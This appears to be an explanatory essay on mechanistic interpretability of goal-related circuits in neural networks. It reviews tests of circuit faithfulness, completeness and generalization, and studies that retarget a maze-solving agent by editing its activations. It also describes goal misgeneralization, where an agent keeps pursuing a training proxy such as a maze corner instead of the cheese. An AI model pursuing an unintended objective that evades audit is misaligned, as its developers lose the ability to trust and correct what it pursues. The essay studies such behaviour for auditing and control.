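# How the Purpose of Studying Goal-Related Circuits Changes What Counts as a Finding

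## Goal-related circuits, four reasons to study them, and three tests of a finding

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers choose the network's architecture and a training procedure, which adjusts the weights until the outputs score well. Nobody specifies how the network should do its task. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that developers almost never understand the mechanisms that training produces. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out those mechanisms by analyzing the trained network's internal parts.

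Most of this work deals with activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed, activations change from input to input. In a language model, the input is text, cut into words or pieces of words called tokens, and the output is a score for each possible next token. In an agent that plays a game or moves around, the input is a picture or description of the surroundings, and the output is an action.

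*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats a network's whole computation as a graph. The nodes are components such as neurons or attention heads (the parts of a language model that carry information from one token's position to another), and the edges are the connections between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. A goal-related circuit, which some authors call a "motivational circuit", is the part of a network that represents what the network is pursuing or turns this into action. The term covers targets, such as a place to reach; plans, which are steps the network works out before taking them; and preferences, which are standing tendencies to bring about one kind of outcome over another. To "pursue" something here means only that the network's outputs tend to bring it about, even when the route to it changes, and doesn't imply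 desire or feeling.

### Four purposes

Sharkey and colleagues list several practical aims for the field, including monitoring AI systems for dangerous cognition, modifying their mechanisms, and predicting what they will do in unseen situations. They also list the scientific aim of learning how such systems work. Applied to goals, these aims give four reasons to study the circuits: auditing, understanding, control and forecasting. A delivery robot that brings parcels to a loading bay can illustrate all four.

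An auditor asks whether the robot has an objective that its developers do not want. Perhaps training also rewarded a full battery, and the robot now abandons parcels in the corridor whenever it passes a charging point.

A researcher who wants to understand the network asks how it produces the driving, such as whether it holds something like a map with the bay marked on it or follows the wall until the bay comes into view. The answer interests this researcher even if nobody uses it. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding more strictly, as the ability to use knowledge of the mechanisms to predict behaviour or reach some other practical goal. Whether usefulness is the right test is still disputed.

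Control is an engineer's purpose: will an edit to the activations or weights change what the robot pursues? The engineer might want to send it to a different bay while it keeps its skill at steering round obstacles. Researchers call such an edit retargeting, and have tried it on a small maze-solving agent. (In AI safety "control" often means the containment of untrusted models, which is another subject.)

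Forecasting means predicting behavior nobody has observed yet, such as how the robot will act in a new building or after another month of training. If a lamp hung over the bay throughout training, the robot may have learned to drive to the lamp rather than to the bay, and the two goals lead to different behavior only where the bay is dark.

An experiment that is nearly enough for one purpose can be only a start for another. Suppose a researcher finds a group of neurons and sends the robot to a different bay by overwriting them. The engineer may need little more. The auditor needs more evidence because other neurons could carry a second objective, and the forecaster still cannot tell whether the edited neurons represent the bay or the lamp.

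### Operations on a network

Nearly all the evidence about circuits comes from a few operations, one of which is probing. A probe is a small model trained to read one piece of information from activations, such as which bay the robot is heading for. Researchers collect activations from many runs, label each run with the right answer, fit the probe on some runs and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, because probes detect correlations, as Sharkey and colleagues stress.

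Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what changes. The crudest way is to set its output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way, and thought the likely reason was that zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the removed component's average output. So they used mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a reference set of inputs.

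In activation patching, also called resampling, the replacement value comes from a run on another input. For example, while the robot drives towards bay 1, a researcher overwrites one component's value with its value from a run towards bay 2. If the robot turns towards bay 2, that component probably carries information about the destination. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) counts patching as a type of ablation.

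Steering adds a chosen vector, a list of numbers, to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Researchers often compute this vector by taking the average activations on examples that show a behaviour and subtracting the average on examples that do not.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons can be hard to read. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) addresses this by approximating the activations, with some error, as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. People can name many of these features. An SAE is not always necessary, though. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 ordinary neurons were enough to account almost perfectly for how Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects.

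### Faithfulness

A proposed circuit is a hypothesis about the network, and faithfulness is the usual first check on it. Researchers keep the circuit running, ablate everything outside it, and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Write M for the full model, C for the circuit and ∅ for the model with every component ablated, and let F be the average score on the behaviour. Arora and colleagues normalize the result like this:

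faithfulness(C) = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a fully ablated one. The formula subtracts the fully ablated model's success rate because that model sometimes succeeds by luck. If the robot reaches the bay in 100% of runs with the full model, 20% with the fully ablated model and 60% with only the circuit working, the circuit's faithfulness is (60 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 0.5.

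The most studied example has nothing to do with goals. Wang and colleagues looked at how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences about Mary and John that end in "John gave a drink to". They found a circuit of 26 attention heads. As their score they took the gap between the model's raw scores, or logits, for the right name and the wrong one. The full model averaged 3.56 and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, so it recovered 87% of the performance. (They did not subtract an ablated baseline.)

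The 87% figure depends a good deal on how Wang and colleagues measured it. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit again with small changes to the method. The score rose substantially when they ablated edges instead of whole nodes. When they did this at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median went well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. The score fell when they patched in values from other sentences instead of the means Wang and colleagues had used, and also when they ablated at every token position. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave a higher score than calculating one percentage from the averages. Scores for individual sentences also varied so widely that the circuit, though faithful on average, failed to match the model on many of them.

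Better measurement would not remove all of these differences, because some of them come from asking different questions. Mean ablation deletes the information that varies across the reference inputs and keeps what is constant. If every reference sentence calls for a name, the information that a name comes next survives the ablation, and the circuit doesn't have to supply it. Zero ablation deletes that information too, so the circuit has to include the mechanism that produces it. Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology".

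An objective that a model pursues on every reference input may be constant in this sense. Mean ablation would then leave it in place, so a circuit that omits it could still get a perfect score. To detect such an objective, researchers need reference inputs on which it is absent or different.

The result of a test can depend heavily on the reference value. In one test, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) kept 67 attention heads and replaced the output of every other head, at the position where the model gives its answer, with a reference value. When the reference values were averages over natural text, the behaviour disappeared, and the margin fell from 1.13 nats (a logarithmic unit of probability) to below zero.

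Faithfulness, as a metric, is also ambiguous. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, splits it into two measures because researchers had been using it to look for two different things. The first is how much of the model's performance a circuit recovers, so a score of 1.3 is better than 1. The second is how closely the circuit matches the full model, so 1.3 is as far off as 0.7. The first may be enough for an engineer who wants a strong effect, but anyone who wants to explain the network needs the second.

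All these scores are based on outputs, and different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps closely match the model's activations at each layer. "The robot stores the position of the bay" and "the robot stores the direction of the next turn" may predict identical driving, and only examining the robot's internals can show which is right. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), describes a case where this problem has arisen in practice. Two research teams explained how the same model solved an algorithmic task, and their explanations both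 appeared valid but contradicted each other.

### Completeness

Suppose an agent seeks a target if either route A or route B in its network is active, and both are active now. The behaviour scores 1 if the agent seeks the target and 0 if it does not. A researcher proposes the circuit {A}. With everything else ablated, A still drives the agent to the target, so the faithfulness is (1 − 0) / (1 − 0) = 1, a perfect result. But the circuit omits B, which is half of the mechanism, so switching off A alone would not stop the agent from seeking the target.

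Wang and colleagues, who use a similar example of two parallel circuits, devised the completeness test for this situation. A complete circuit behaves like the model and goes on doing so as parts drop out of both. For every subset K of the circuit C, the following quantity should be small:

incompleteness(K) = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

For the two-route agent the sums are short.

| Proposed circuit | K, the part removed | Circuit without K | Model without K | Incompleteness |
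|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {A} | A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {A, B} | nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {A, B} | A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {A, B} | B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {A, B} | A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit {A} fails as badly as this scale allows, and {A, B} passes for every subset.

Language models contain such backups. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit gap shrank by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. Judged by faithfulness alone, a smaller circuit without those backup heads was better than the 26-head circuit, because its score was closer to the full model's, within 0.1. But the smaller circuit was much easier to prove incomplete.

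The origin of backups is less clear. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that ordinary training by itself, on data with a certain hierarchical structure, spreads a function over several components that can replace one another.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, trace incompleteness largely to OR arrangements like that of the toy agent, and show why standard searches miss them. Ablating either A or B alone changes nothing, because the other is still there. A method that estimates each component's effect separately will therefore discard both, while one that prunes step by step discards one and keeps the other, which has become indispensable. Restoration can identify both, because in a run that starts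 with both routes off, restoring either A or B brings the behaviour back. But it misses parts that work only together, since restoring just one of them has no effect. Chen and colleagues combine ablation with restoration.

The full test covers every subset of a circuit, and a circuit with 26 parts has about 67 million, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. They found no serious gap when they tested random subsets and whole classes of heads. But the circuit failed a harder check, a search for the worst case, which found subsets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, against a full score of 3.56.

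Many researchers use a test that takes less computation. Arora and colleagues remove the entire circuit from the model and measure what remains, with 0 as the perfect result. This is a rescaled version of the formula above with K = C. The test detects the error in {A}, since the model without A still scores 1, but it fails after a small change to the toy agent. Suppose both routes act through a shared component D, which turns a bearing into a step, and the proposed circuit is {A, D}. Removing the whole circuit removes D and stops the agent, so the test gives a perfect 0 even though the circuit omits B. Removing only A reveals the omission, because the circuit then scores 0 while the model, which still has B and D, scores 1. B could be the component an auditor needs to find.

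Completeness is therefore the test researchers most often skip. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced a widely used search method, does not claim that its circuits are complete, because completeness is so hard to test. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance.

### Generalization

A finding generalizes if the score stays the same on new inputs, on networks trained from other random starting points (seeds), or on other models. In the toy agent, this test also reveals the missing route. On inputs where only B is active, the full agent still scores 1 but the circuit {A} scores 0, so faithfulness falls from 1 on the original inputs to 0 on the new ones.

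A small change in the input can change a circuit's faithfulness score. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of circuits on a different kind of sentence from the kind used to find them. A GPT-2 circuit with 5% of the model's edges, found on sentences about two people, had a faithfulness of 0.07 on two-person sentences and −0.62 on three-person sentences.

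Instead of comparing scores, researchers may rerun the search and compare the circuits it finds. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), it averaged only 0.561 when the researchers drew fresh samples from the same data and searched again. Some of that instability comes from the search method rather than the network. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a different method found steadier circuits with comparable faithfulness. The same paper reports that sentences built on different templates activate distinct circuits, a source of variation that a better search would not remove.

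So it matters what is supposed to stay the same. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), two draws of example prompts gave circuits for the model Gemma-2-2B whose edges overlapped moderately, with a Jaccard index between 0.58 and 0.77. The steering vectors built from those circuits were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.97 (1 means the vectors point the same way), and their effects on behaviour barely differed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* similarly reports that networks trained on the same kind of task from different seeds can learn the same algorithm but represent its parts differently. A researcher can cite such results to support a claim to have found the algorithm, but they don't justify expecting a goal to be in the same place in a new model as in the old one.

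### Three kinds of causal question

These tests rest on a distinction between three kinds of question, which *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Questions about association are about which things occur together. Questions about intervention are about what happens when somebody changes something. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a single past case if something had been different.

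Their example is refusal, in which a language model declines harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that this intervention works under the conditions tested, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will be the same against new ways of getting around refusals. The counterfactual question is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it had complied with.

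The toy agent shows why answering one question does not answer the next. If we add a component that copies the value of A and that nothing else in the network reads, a probe on the copy predicts the agent's behaviour exactly as well as a probe on A. Yet ablating the copy changes nothing, so even a perfect association does not establish an effect. If A is active in every run and B in 70% of them, ablating A stops the agent in 30% of runs. This is a sound result about interventions, but an investigator cannot infer from it whether ablating A would have stopped the agent on the one occasion when it did damage, because that depends on whether B was active at the time.

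This is easier in networks than in medicine because researchers can repeat a run exactly. They can feed in the same input, ablate A, and see what happens. But the result covers only that input and that edit. Joshi and colleagues argue that extending it to other inputs requires a structural model, which describes how the variables inside the network depend on one another. For this agent, the model would have to include B.

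## A maze-solving agent whose target could be moved

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for goals inside a policy network, which is a network that chooses an agent's actions. As far as they knew, nobody had pinpointed a goal in a trained policy network before. The agent appears as a mouse in a maze with one piece of cheese. Its network has 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million weights. At each step, the network takes in a small picture of the whole maze and assigns probabilities to moving up, down, left or right and to staying put. It has no memory, so each move depends only on the current picture. The mouse always starts at the bottom left, and the mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path between any two squares.

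The team used a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a study of agents that stay competent in new surroundings but pursue the wrong thing there. Training ran for 200 million steps in 100,000 random mazes, with a reward each time the mouse reached the cheese, which was always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. Heading for the top right was therefore a good start in every training maze, and the rewards did little to separate that habit from pursuing cheese.

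When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to it in some mazes. In others it passed the turning to the cheese and continued towards the top-right corner, and in some it reached neither. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 such networks, with the cheese confined during training to regions from 1 × 1 to 15 × 15 squares. When the cheese had always been in the corner, the mouse later ignored cheese anywhere else. The networks kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the training region was quite large. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the 5 × 5 network, whose mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

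### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters across a whole picture and keeps the picture's layout. Its output is a stack of grids called channels, each a coarse map of the maze. About halfway through, this network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations.

The team searched the channels by eye, using an editor that let them move the cheese and watch the activations change. They had described the search some months before the paper in a forum post of the same title, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly but reliably less likely to go for the cheese, with no other apparent effect. In all, the team found eleven channels that visibly tracked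 the cheese. They would have missed any channel that encoded the cheese's position in a way that was hard to see.

So far the evidence was mostly an association between the channels' values and the cheese's position. To find out what the channels do, the team used resampling, which replaces their values with those from a different maze. If the eleven channels affect the mouse's behavior only by representing where the cheese is, values from a maze with the cheese in the same position should leave that behavior unchanged, even though the walls are different. Values from a maze with the cheese somewhere else should make the mouse behave as though its own cheese had moved there.

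Mini and colleagues tried this on 200 mazes. They recorded whether the most probable action changed at the decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner split. It changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different position, and in 11% when it was in the same position.

The 11% would be zero if the channels carried only the cheese's position, so they must also carry something else about the maze that has a weaker effect on the mouse's choice. The 60% of decisions that stayed the same after a change of position are harder to interpret. Sometimes the new position lies in the same direction as the old one, so the action should stay the same, and sometimes the mouse was going to the corner anyway. But other parts of the network may also have kept transmitting the true position.

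Another version of the test covered every free square in 30 mazes and measured the average change in action probabilities. As a control, the team also resampled eleven other channels chosen at random.

| Resampled channels | Cheese in the same position | Cheese in a random position |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese mattered for the cheese-tracking channels and hardly at all for the others. But the contrast is modest, and the cheese-tracking channels disturbed the mouse more than the random ones did even when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues concede that the result is weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate, and they suspect they had picked channels with a large effect on behaviour in general. They add that the average can be the same for many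 tiny changes as for a few big ones at important squares, which may be why the decision squares gave the clearer result.

For someone who wants to understand the network, these results cover about half of a circuit, because they show what information the channels carry but not what the later layers do with it. In the forum post, the team acknowledged that they did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses any of the eleven channels. Channel 42 particularly puzzled them because editing it affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

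### Moving the target

An engineer can use a circuit that is only partly mapped. If the position encoded in channel 55 steers the mouse, changing that position should send the mouse somewhere else. Mini and colleagues tested this by setting a single activation in that channel, one of the 32,768, to +5.5, a strength they had tuned by hand on one maze. They changed nothing else and did not retrain the network. The mouse often ignored the cheese and walked to the part of the maze matching the activation's position, still finding its way between the walls.

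It did not always work. Just as the unedited mouse sometimes ignores the cheese, the edited one sometimes ignored the new target. To put a number on this, the team calculated how probable each step of the direct path to the target was and took the geometric mean, which makes short and long paths comparable:

path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps and each p is the probability of the right action at that step. The result, averaged over all squares the mouse can stand on in 13 × 13 mazes, was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels with a weaker push of +1.0 in each.

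These figures sound better than they are, because errors accumulate along a path. A mouse that takes each step correctly with probability 0.647 completes a ten-step path without a mistake in about 1.3% of attempts, and at 0.695 in about 2.6%. It may still arrive after a detour, which the measure does not count. The team also removed the cheese from the mazes for these tests to reduce noise. The figures therefore measure how well an edit attracts a mouse with no cheese to go to, which is easier than overruling an existing target.

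Retargeting succeeded less often the farther the target was from the path between the start and the top-right corner, although the edit raised the chance of reaching a square at every distance. A team member, replying to a reader's question on the forum post, guessed that the success rate in the largest mazes was 50% for the top-left corner and about 14% for the bottom-right. Mini and colleagues report that retargeting gets harder as mazes grow, but Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, wrote in a follow-up post that the agent tended to be less retargetable in smaller mazes and that he did not know why.

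In the most informative comparison, the researchers left the network unedited and put real cheese on the target square. The mouse was more likely to go there than under any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has further cheese-seeking circuits outside the eleven channels. That is probably right, though the comparison alone does not prove it. Real cheese produces a pattern of positive and negative activations in each channel, and setting one activation to a round value only crudely imitates that pattern. This may be part of the reason the edits worked less well than real cheese.

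An engineer might accept missing some circuits, as long as the mouse goes where it should often enough. But someone who wants to be sure the mouse won't go for the cheese needs to find them all, because any circuit they miss is another way for it to reach the cheese.

### Vectors that work in one direction

The team's earliest success, before they had found channel 55, was a steering vector. To make the "cheese vector", they ran the network on a maze with the cheese and on the same maze without it, both times with the mouse at the start, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

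cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

Then they subtracted this vector from the activations at every step of the mouse's journey. At the starting square the effect is trivial, because the subtraction leaves exactly the activations of a maze without cheese. Everywhere else the activations are different, so the subtraction no longer gives exactly that result. Across 100 mazes, the edit still substantially reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. Random numbers of a similar size just made the mouse's movements incoherent.

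Adding the vector should have made the mouse pursue cheese more strongly, but it had no effect. Grietzer proposed that the vector changes whether the network registers cheese at one particular place. Subtracting it would hide the cheese, while adding it would only signal cheese that the network had already detected. If so, a vector from one maze should work in another maze with the cheese in the same place. The team found that it did work when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, and that it had no effect when the cheese was elsewhere. In a few mazes, though, subtracting the vector did not have the same effect on the mouse's behavior as actually removing the cheese.

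Turner then looked for a vector for the top-right corner. The two inputs were a normal maze and a copy in which a corridor led up to the corner. Adding the difference between their activations to the network drew the mouse to the corner from other positions, and often in other mazes. Larger multiples sometimes had more effect, until at some point the mouse's movements became incoherent. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. But subtracting the corner vector did not make the mouse any less likely to go to the corner, and Turner did not know why.

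Perhaps the two puzzles have the same answer. The researchers tested the cheese vector in mazes that already had cheese, so there was nothing to add, and the corner vector in mazes without the extra corridor, so there was nothing to subtract. On this reading, the corner vector encodes an open route to the corner rather than a liking for it, and subtracting it should have an effect in a maze that has the corridor, which would be simple to test.

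Whatever the reason, the asymmetry makes the vectors less useful for control. They can suppress the agent's pursuit of cheese and strengthen its pull towards the corner, but its developers would want to keep the pursuit and remove the pull.

This case is also awkward for auditing, because the eleven channels belong to the objective the developers intended, while the unwanted objective is the corner. The team learned about the corner by watching where the mouse went, and they claim to have identified circuits for only one of the network's goals. An auditor who hadn't seen the network run, but found eleven channels that follow the cheese and respond to resampling roughly as expected, might well have approved it as a cheese-seeker.

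### Forecasts made without the circuit

Mini and colleagues open their paper with the hope that understanding a system's goals will help people predict what it will do in new situations. They make a fairly good forecast, but it does not use the circuit.

They ran the mouse in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the mouse had to choose between cheese and corner. Then they fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese. The measurements were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, and both the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. On mazes held back from the fitting, the regression was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always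 predicting "yes".

All three distances come from the maze, and measuring them doesn't require looking inside the network, so the forecast would have been just as accurate if the team had never found channel 55.

The regression still suggested that straight-line distance to the cheese mattered, even after the team had allowed for the number of steps. The mouse has to walk along corridors and the network receives the whole maze at once, so an agent that simply weighed rewards against walking time would have no use for straight-line distance. The team took this as a sign that cheese nearby in the image triggers the pursuit of cheese. However, the effect is small. The regression's accuracy was still 81.7% without straight-line distance, and the team were more cautious about calling this distance a cause than they were about the number of steps.

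Such a reading can easily go wrong. An earlier version of the analysis included a fourth measurement, the distance from the decision square to the corner region, and its weight had the opposite sign to the one the team expected. A reader of the forum post warned that when measurements are closely correlated, even the signs of their weights may mislead. The team reran the regression on many random subsets of the data and the measurements, decided that the odd result was a statistical artefact, and left it out of the paper.

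Forecasting from the circuit might mean using the activations in the eleven channels to predict which way the mouse will turn, or using the later layers to work out in which kinds of maze it will go to the corner instead of the cheese. Either forecast would need the half of the circuit that the team did not have.

A forecast could also be based on training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 maze agents to fetch an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Many of the agents were then trained to fetch a different object. Brown and Young tested each agent in new mazes on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first. The agents had not been trained to choose between two unfamiliar objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, fitted separately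 for each agent, correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in 89.73% of held-out pairs.

The choices also depended on training in regular ways. Shape usually counted for more than colour, and a preference from the first stage often persisted through the second, even when the second stage no longer rewarded it. If the two training objects shared a feature, that feature grew stronger and hindered the learning of new ones. Brown and Young built these regularities into a model with a few variables that simulates how an agent's preferences develop during training. It predicts the agent's choices from the training sequence alone, and it also worked for kinds of training sequence it had not been fitted to. Brown and Young never look for a circuit, and it remains to be shown that examining the network helps forecast what a small maze agent will pursue. However, their method requires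 a record of the training, which an outsider who receives a finished model may not have.

### What readers expected

Shortly before publishing, Turner asked the forum's readers to predict what the team had found. He posted the questionnaire as TurnTrout in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. Shard theory, which inspired the project, holds that training gives an agent several goals, each active in certain situations, rather than a single objective that it always pursues. He asked in advance to guard against hindsight, since nearly any result can look obvious once somebody has explained it.

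One question was whether the team could easily send the mouse to a range of destinations, in at least 75% of mazes, by editing no more than 0.01% of the activations by hand. Five readers put the chance at 1%, 10%, 15%, 35% and 40%. When up to 10% of the activations could be edited, their answers ranged from 25% to 90%. They were much more confident that the team could make the mouse lose interest in cheese. Three readers put the chance of halving the rate at which it got the cheese, without much harm to its pursuit of the corner, at 85%, 90% and 92%.

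The readers were right to expect that suppression would be easy, but most of them underestimated how much an edit to a single activation, 0.003% of the layer, could do. The results don't fully settle the question about destinations, because the team reported path probabilities instead of the share of mazes in which it could reach a range of targets. The sceptics were partly right about distant targets. One reader was 75% confident that the team would not get the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes in a third of attempts. The team roughly estimated that it could reach the top left that often, but not the bottom right.

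Readers disagreed more about the network's goals. One gave an 80% probability that it has a single objective over which it plans, and another gave 0.5%. The second reader put 99% on something stranger than either a single objective or several situational ones.

The prediction exercise had gaps. One participant had already talked to the team about the results. Another commenter said that errors are easy to explain away when a prediction is only a number, and that it would be better to write down which assumption each prediction rests on. Turner recorded personal predictions throughout the project but admits forgetting to make one before trying the edit to channel 55.

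### Belief or motive

One reader's response to the questionnaire anticipated the main objection to the study. The reader gave a 99% chance that the team would find something that steers the mouse's decisions and is easy to interpret, if early detection of the cheese counted, but a 15% chance if it had to be in the last layers, where the network selects an action. The same reader gave about a 12% chance that someone could change the agent's goal without affecting its general maze-solving, if this meant more than editing where it perceives the cheese.

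After the results came out, a commenter on the forum post objected that channel 55 could simply encode a belief about where the cheese is, rather than being part of a motive to seek it. If somebody moves the cheese, the agent's model of the maze should change, but its motive should not. Similarly, if a person walking to the kitchen for a sandwich is falsely told that it is in the garden, they will go outside, but they will want the sandwich as much as before.

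The experiments do not rule this out, and some favour it. Resampling and the +5.5 edit both change the position in the channel, and the mouse should follow the new position whether it is a belief or a target. Grietzer's explanation of the cheese vector, that it hides the cheese, is about perception.

The team gave two replies. One was that the channels do not all do the same job. Channels 42, 55 and 88 all encode the cheese's position, but each seemed to start a computation that encourages the agent to pursue the cheese under slightly different conditions. A general-purpose record of the cheese's position would not need several versions with different conditions for acting on it. This reply is somewhat persuasive, but it depends on the part of the network that the team understood least.

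The other reply was to question the distinction. On this view, "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the mouse to a particular place, which is the cheese's location when there is cheese. Channel 55 belongs to that part, so editing it edits the motivation. Any motive must be made of parts that are not motives, and taking one apart will feel odd at first.

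The objector agreed that motives must reduce to simpler parts but argued that the distinction still matters. Changing a mouse's belief about one object reliably changes where the mouse goes. But a much more capable agent makes complicated plans, and nobody could work out which false belief would make it put all the red balls in the blue basket. Controlling such an agent would require editing whatever ranks the outcomes. The team agreed, but said they were less interested in control through retargeting than in learning how training forms motives, which they hoped would help them design better training.

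By this point the two sides no longer disagreed about the network. Whether the edited numbers are a belief or a motive doesn't matter for steering a mouse, but it could matter a great deal for steering more capable agents and for audits. An auditor who has found a belief about the cheese still doesn't know whether the agent wants the cheese, avoids it or uses it as a landmark.

Experiments can, at least in principle, separate decoding the picture from choosing moves. One commenter suggested subtracting the cheese vector at each layer in turn. Subtracting it from the input picture would just erase the cheese, and the subtraction should keep working while the network is still decoding the picture. The layer where it stops working would be roughly where the choice of moves begins.

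Language models allow another kind of intervention because their attention heads have a built-in division that convolutional networks like the mouse's lack. A head's query determines what it looks for, and its keys and values determine what it finds. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes transplanting the query without the keys and values, or the reverse, from one run to another, and using such transplants to steer a model towards a chosen sub-goal.

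Researchers can also compare behaviour with a decoded belief. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) checks a language model's moves on a grid against both the real grid and a map decoded from the model's activations. A move that is wrong on the real grid but right on the decoded map probably reflects a mistaken belief rather than a different goal. The comparison is only reliable if the decoded map is accurate. Of the moves that were wrong on the map, 86.6% were right on the real grid for 7 × 7 grids and 61.1% for 15 × 15, so the agent was probably using information that was missing from the map or decoded incorrectly.

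### Other networks, other targets

Turner tried the cheese vector method on the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, after recording an 80% chance that it would work on at least 7 of the 14. It worked on nearly all of them. The 1 × 1 network never went out of its way for cheese, so there was nothing to suppress, and the 2 × 2 network did so too rarely to give a clear result. The method therefore generalizes across networks with the same architecture and similar training, but Turner had to compute a new vector for each one, and the result doesn't mean that channel 55 would represent the cheese in other networks.

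A network trained to collect several objects may work differently. In Heist, a related maze game, the player must collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order to reach a gem. In a smaller convolutional network trained on this game, the same channels responded to all of these objects, at different levels of activation, and the levels rose as the agent picked up each key. In an open maze without locks, the agent went for the blue key first in 93% of runs. Adding the same number to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key first in 94%. Making it go for the red key first was harder. The best number for that layer did so in 52% of runs, and the best number for an earlier layer in 75%. It was also difficult to predict which number would produce which target.

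A researcher looking in this network for a "blue key channel" like the cheese channels would not have found one. The crude edit still redirected the agent, perhaps because it made the activations resemble those from later in the game, when the blue key is already gone. As with the mouse, the edit can change the target without showing how the network normally selects one.

Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, is a harder test because the player has to survive, fight, gather materials and make tools, and many tasks require completing others first. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, a forum post from 2025, reports two attempts to retarget an agent trained on this game. The agent has about 5 million weights and is a transformer, the architecture that language models use. The hope was that such a varied game would produce a general ability to reason towards goals, which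 one could then redirect to a new goal.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* first trained probes to predict, from the agent's activations, which achievement it would complete next, which item it would gather or craft next, and which square it would interact with next. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw game description that the agent receives as input, since the situation usually makes it clear what a competent player will do. Using the probes as steering vectors did not make the agent pursue anything else. The author concludes that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals. The failed steering is better evidence for this than the comparison with the raw input. The cheese channels might have failed that comparison too, because the cheese is visible in the picture of the maze.

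The other attempt changed the weights. The author trained copies of the agent further, each with a reward for only one thing, such as killing cows, making torches or placing stone on water, and with a heavy penalty on changes to the weights, then copied only the most-changed weights into the original agent. Replacing between 500 and 50,000 of its 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the fully retrained copy on the new task. Retraining on the same reward in different game worlds changed many of the same weights, and an agent given the weights for two tasks mostly pursued both.

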